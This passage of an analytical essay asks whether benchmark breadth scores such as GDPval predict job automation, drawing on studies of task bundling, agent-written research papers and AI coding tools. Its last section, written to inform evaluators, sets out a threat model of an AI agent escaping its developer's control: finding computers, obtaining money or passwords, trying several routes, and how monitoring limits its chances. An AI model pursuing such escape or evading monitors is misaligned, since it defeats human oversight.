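This is an upper limit. If writing briefs and reviewing the model's work takes four of the 16 freed hours, the factor falls to 40/28, or 1.43. The company also needs enough hospitals that want quotes, or the manager will have spare time.

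If a model instantly did the work that fills half of an account manager's hours, the account manager could produce at most twice as much. This limit rises slowly at first and then very quickly, reaching 10 times at 90% of the hours and 20 times at 95%. As long as some of the work still needs a person, output depends on how fast the account manager does that part. A model could therefore improve a great deal on benchmark tasks without coming much closer to replacing anyone, and later progress on the remaining 10% of the work could have a far larger effect.

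The calculation assumes that the remaining work stays the same, but people with more time for it may do it better. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) analyses a job in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, as in Kremer's theory. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others. For example, if a job has five tasks, each with a quality of 0.8, the product is 0.33. If a machine does four of them perfectly, the product rises to 0.8. If the worker also uses the freed time to raise the quality of the fifth task to 0.95, the product rises to 0.95.

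The worker's remaining task also becomes more valuable. Raising the fifth task by 0.1 adds about 0.04 to the product when the other four are at 0.8, and 0.1 when they are perfect. Gans and Goldfarb therefore conclude that pay can rise when a machine does part of a job. They also argue that averaging the automation risk of separate tasks overstates how many workers AI will displace when the tasks depend on each other. Their argument concerns indices of occupations' exposure to AI, but a breadth score is also an average over tasks, so reading it as the share of a job that AI can replace would be the same mistake.

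### Jobs that are easy or hard to split

A company that can split a job doesn't need a model that can do all of it. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that employers pay for jobs, which are bundles of tasks, and that the effect of AI depends on how much it costs the employer to split them. When splitting costs little, AI does some of the tasks and the worker is left with a narrower job. Employment or earnings can then fall if customers don't buy much more as the product gets cheaper. When splitting costs a lot, AI helps the worker do the job better but doesn't replace them.

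Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance summarises a talk on the same research that gives three reasons why tasks stay bundled in one job: some actions have to be coordinated, knowledge from one task helps with another, and an employer can measure some results only jointly. The talk uses radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace them, yet radiology is now among the best-paid specialties and is hiring at record levels. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases.

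If the account manager uses what they learned while preparing the quote to negotiate with the hospital, splitting the two tasks would make the negotiation worse. If they only read out the total, the company could have a model prepare quotes for ten account managers' clients and employ four people to talk to those clients. The same GDPval score fits both outcomes, so it can't show how many account managers a company will need.

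### An Epoch researcher tries to hand over his own work

Direct tests of whole jobs are rare. In February 2026 a researcher at Epoch AI picked three pieces of work that he and his colleagues had already done and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an AI agent to do each one. He judged each result by whether he would use it.

| Work | Result in February 2026 | When he gave an even chance of success |
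|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 parameters | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied survey data | A readable article with so many small faults that he would rather start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

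Writing the newsletter article is close to a GDPval task. Claude Opus 4.5 had the data, a clear assignment, and links to earlier articles as a guide to style. It also got about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback, which GDPval doesn't allow. The revisions fixed some problems, such as missing graphs, but introduced new ones.

Publishing the article normally takes a person about two hours and little thought, but it requires working in live accounts, which GDPval leaves out. Claude struggled to copy the text from one website to another. ChatGPT's agent managed it, but at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent a garbled version to more than 10,000 subscribers. A bad draft in GDPval loses a comparison, but nobody outside the test sees it.

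The researcher doesn't expect to lose his job once models can do all three things, because he would move on to other work. For example, he says that if a model could write better questions for Epoch's podcast in advance, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the interview. He thinks that people who reduce a job to one task will tend to predict its automation too early.

This is one person's judgment of his own work, based on tasks he chose and expected to be hard, and on models that are now old. But Epoch's later tests support the same conclusion, since newer models still fell short of the standard for an employee. The article also argues that GDPval has failed as a leading indicator, because models matched experts while AI's economic effects stayed small. That is weaker evidence, since companies can take years to adopt a technology that already works.

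### Research projects that the original authors rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole projects. The team took the central questions of two research papers that weren't yet public and gave each to an agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new tables of data differ from the data a model is suited to. Researchers who wrote the original papers were then asked to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

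The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. For each project it had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credit, and full web access. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject". One called the experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal could work.

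The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers, and needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in the scaffold. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept".

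The agents' judgment was much worse. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. An AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but listed them alongside minor ones. The agents needed to rethink the research, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

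The chain calculation doesn't describe these failures well. The agents could do nearly every step and would probably have scored high on a benchmark that gave them the steps one at a time. But they were poor at choosing the next step and at recognising when a result wasn't good enough. Those skills are a large part of combining tasks in research, so the fourth premise clearly failed here.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and nobody tested what a human researcher could do in six days under the same conditions. The agents also got some help, including a 24-hour extension and a request to rewrite their papers more clearly. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and saw nearly all of the same failures,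 so neither Claude nor OpenClaw alone explains them. The team plans to test Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, which may do better.

### More code, but few extra releases

Software development is a large-scale example of AI speeding up one part of a job. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from the same calendar week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

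| Measure | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Developers saved 180% more sets of changes but published only 30% more releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value below 1 means that more code is of limited use without more human work at the next stage.

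A simple version of the formula shows how strong the limit is. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1 and counting equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(0.5*X*⁻³ + 0.5*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *X* doubles and *H* stays the same, output rises by 21%, and even an infinite *X* would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustration, but for any elasticity below 1, there is a limit to how much better code-writing alone can raise output.

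The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had broadly increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the researchers can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

Counting releases could understate the gain, because a developer might put more features into each release. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the increase in code may reflect a busy period, although the researchers matched developers on earlier activity and ran placebo tests with non-AI tools. The study is still good evidence that a large improvement in one task can lead to only a small improvement in finished products. It doesn't measure how well a model would do if it handled every stage itself.

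### Companies can change the work

All of these limits depend on how companies organise work now, which can change. An account team could give a model clear requests, keep the current price sheet in one place, and have the finance department publish its rules on discounts. Preparing a real quote would then be much more like a GDPval task. This is probably the best reason to think that self-contained benchmarks understate the effect of AI. Their tasks may be unlike most office work today but fairly similar to the work that companies will design for models.

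Someone has to write those requests and rules, and the time they spend reduces the gain. A company that can write a rule once and use it for thousands of quotes spends less time per quote, so high-volume work should change first. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can clear later hold-ups as long as technical or institutional knowledge doesn't define the process. By that standard, checking that every quote names its price sheet is a good candidate for automation, but deciding how far to trust a client that pays late isn't.

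*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* defines the long run as the period in which companies can also change what each job includes. Its model doesn't predict whether jobs become broader or narrower. When AI takes over steps, one person needs fewer skills to cover a broad job, but dividing the work between people can become cheaper too. The gains also come in jumps. Small improvements in AI may change nothing until one makes it worthwhile to give AI a longer chain of steps, and then the company reassigns several steps at once. If jobs change slowly after benchmark scores rise, that is therefore weak evidence that the scores mean nothing.

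Brand and Burnham expect scores and usefulness to rise together, and they compare the likely effect to that of coding agents on programming. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. On their view, a model that won every GDPval comparison would change most of the 44 occupations but could not do any of them on its own. Evidence from software supports this so far, since developers produce far more code and still review it.

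### Breadth scores as a warning sign of loss of control

Clark treats GDPval's breadth as a warning about the economy. He argues that if models can fill roles in 44 occupations about as well as people, "extremely strange things" will happen to the economy. A rising breadth score might also look like an early warning of loss of control, the risk that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them and people can no longer stop or correct them. This is because a model that can handle finance, law and engineering has more ways to act than one that can only write code.

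The score leaves out some of the abilities that matter most for loss of control. An agent trying to run copies of itself outside its developer's control would have to find computers it could reach, obtain money or passwords, and change its plan when something failed. GDPval tests little of this, because the brief gives the model its goal and most of the information it needs. APEX-Agents and AA-Briefcase test information gathering, but only for a goal that someone else has set.

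The score also depends on things that hardly matter for this risk. GPT-5 lost GDPval comparisons mainly because of formatting errors, which wouldn't hold back an agent trying to move money. Benchmarks also leave out knowledge of a particular firm's habits. A model needs that knowledge to replace an account manager, but it is of little use to an agent with its own ends unless the agent is trying to deceive the firm's staff. So the reasons a high score overstates a model's readiness for a job are only partly reasons to worry less about control.

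An employee has to do every part of the job, including the parts they are bad at, while an agent with its own ends can choose an approach that suits it. If it has five independent approaches, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67,

or 67%. The same arithmetic that makes a five-step job unreliable makes a goal with five alternative routes fairly likely to succeed. Two things lower the figure. Each route may itself be a long chain, and a failed attempt may alert people who then block the others. Monitoring that catches the first failure would leave the agent with only its initial 20%.

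An average can also hide the ability that matters most. Kirgis and colleagues note that many forecasts of explosive AI progress depend on AI systems doing AI research. Software developers account for five of GDPval's 220 public tasks, so if a model's win-or-tie rate on those five rose from 50% to 100%, its breadth score would rise by only 1.1 percentage points. The two rejected papers suggest that models still lacked the judgment for open-ended research in mid-2026. But Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development needs such research and how much consists of improving results on a known measure, which agents already do well.

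Their experiment comes closer to testing autonomy than a breadth score does, because the agents had an open question, a budget and six days to use as they liked. The agents rented computers, repaired them and collected reviews by email, as an agent acting on its own would need to do. They were also bad at managing their resources and at abandoning a failing plan, which would hamper such an agent. However, the researchers set the goal and told the agents they were being evaluated.

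Patwardhan et al. and Brand and Burnham discuss breadth scores as evidence of economic usefulness. Neither paper cites a developer or evaluator that uses the scores to assess the risk of losing control, though some companies may do so in their own risk assessments. An evaluator using GDPval this way would do better to report each occupation separately and to run some tasks with only a broad goal, a budget and no files, so that the model had to work out what to do.
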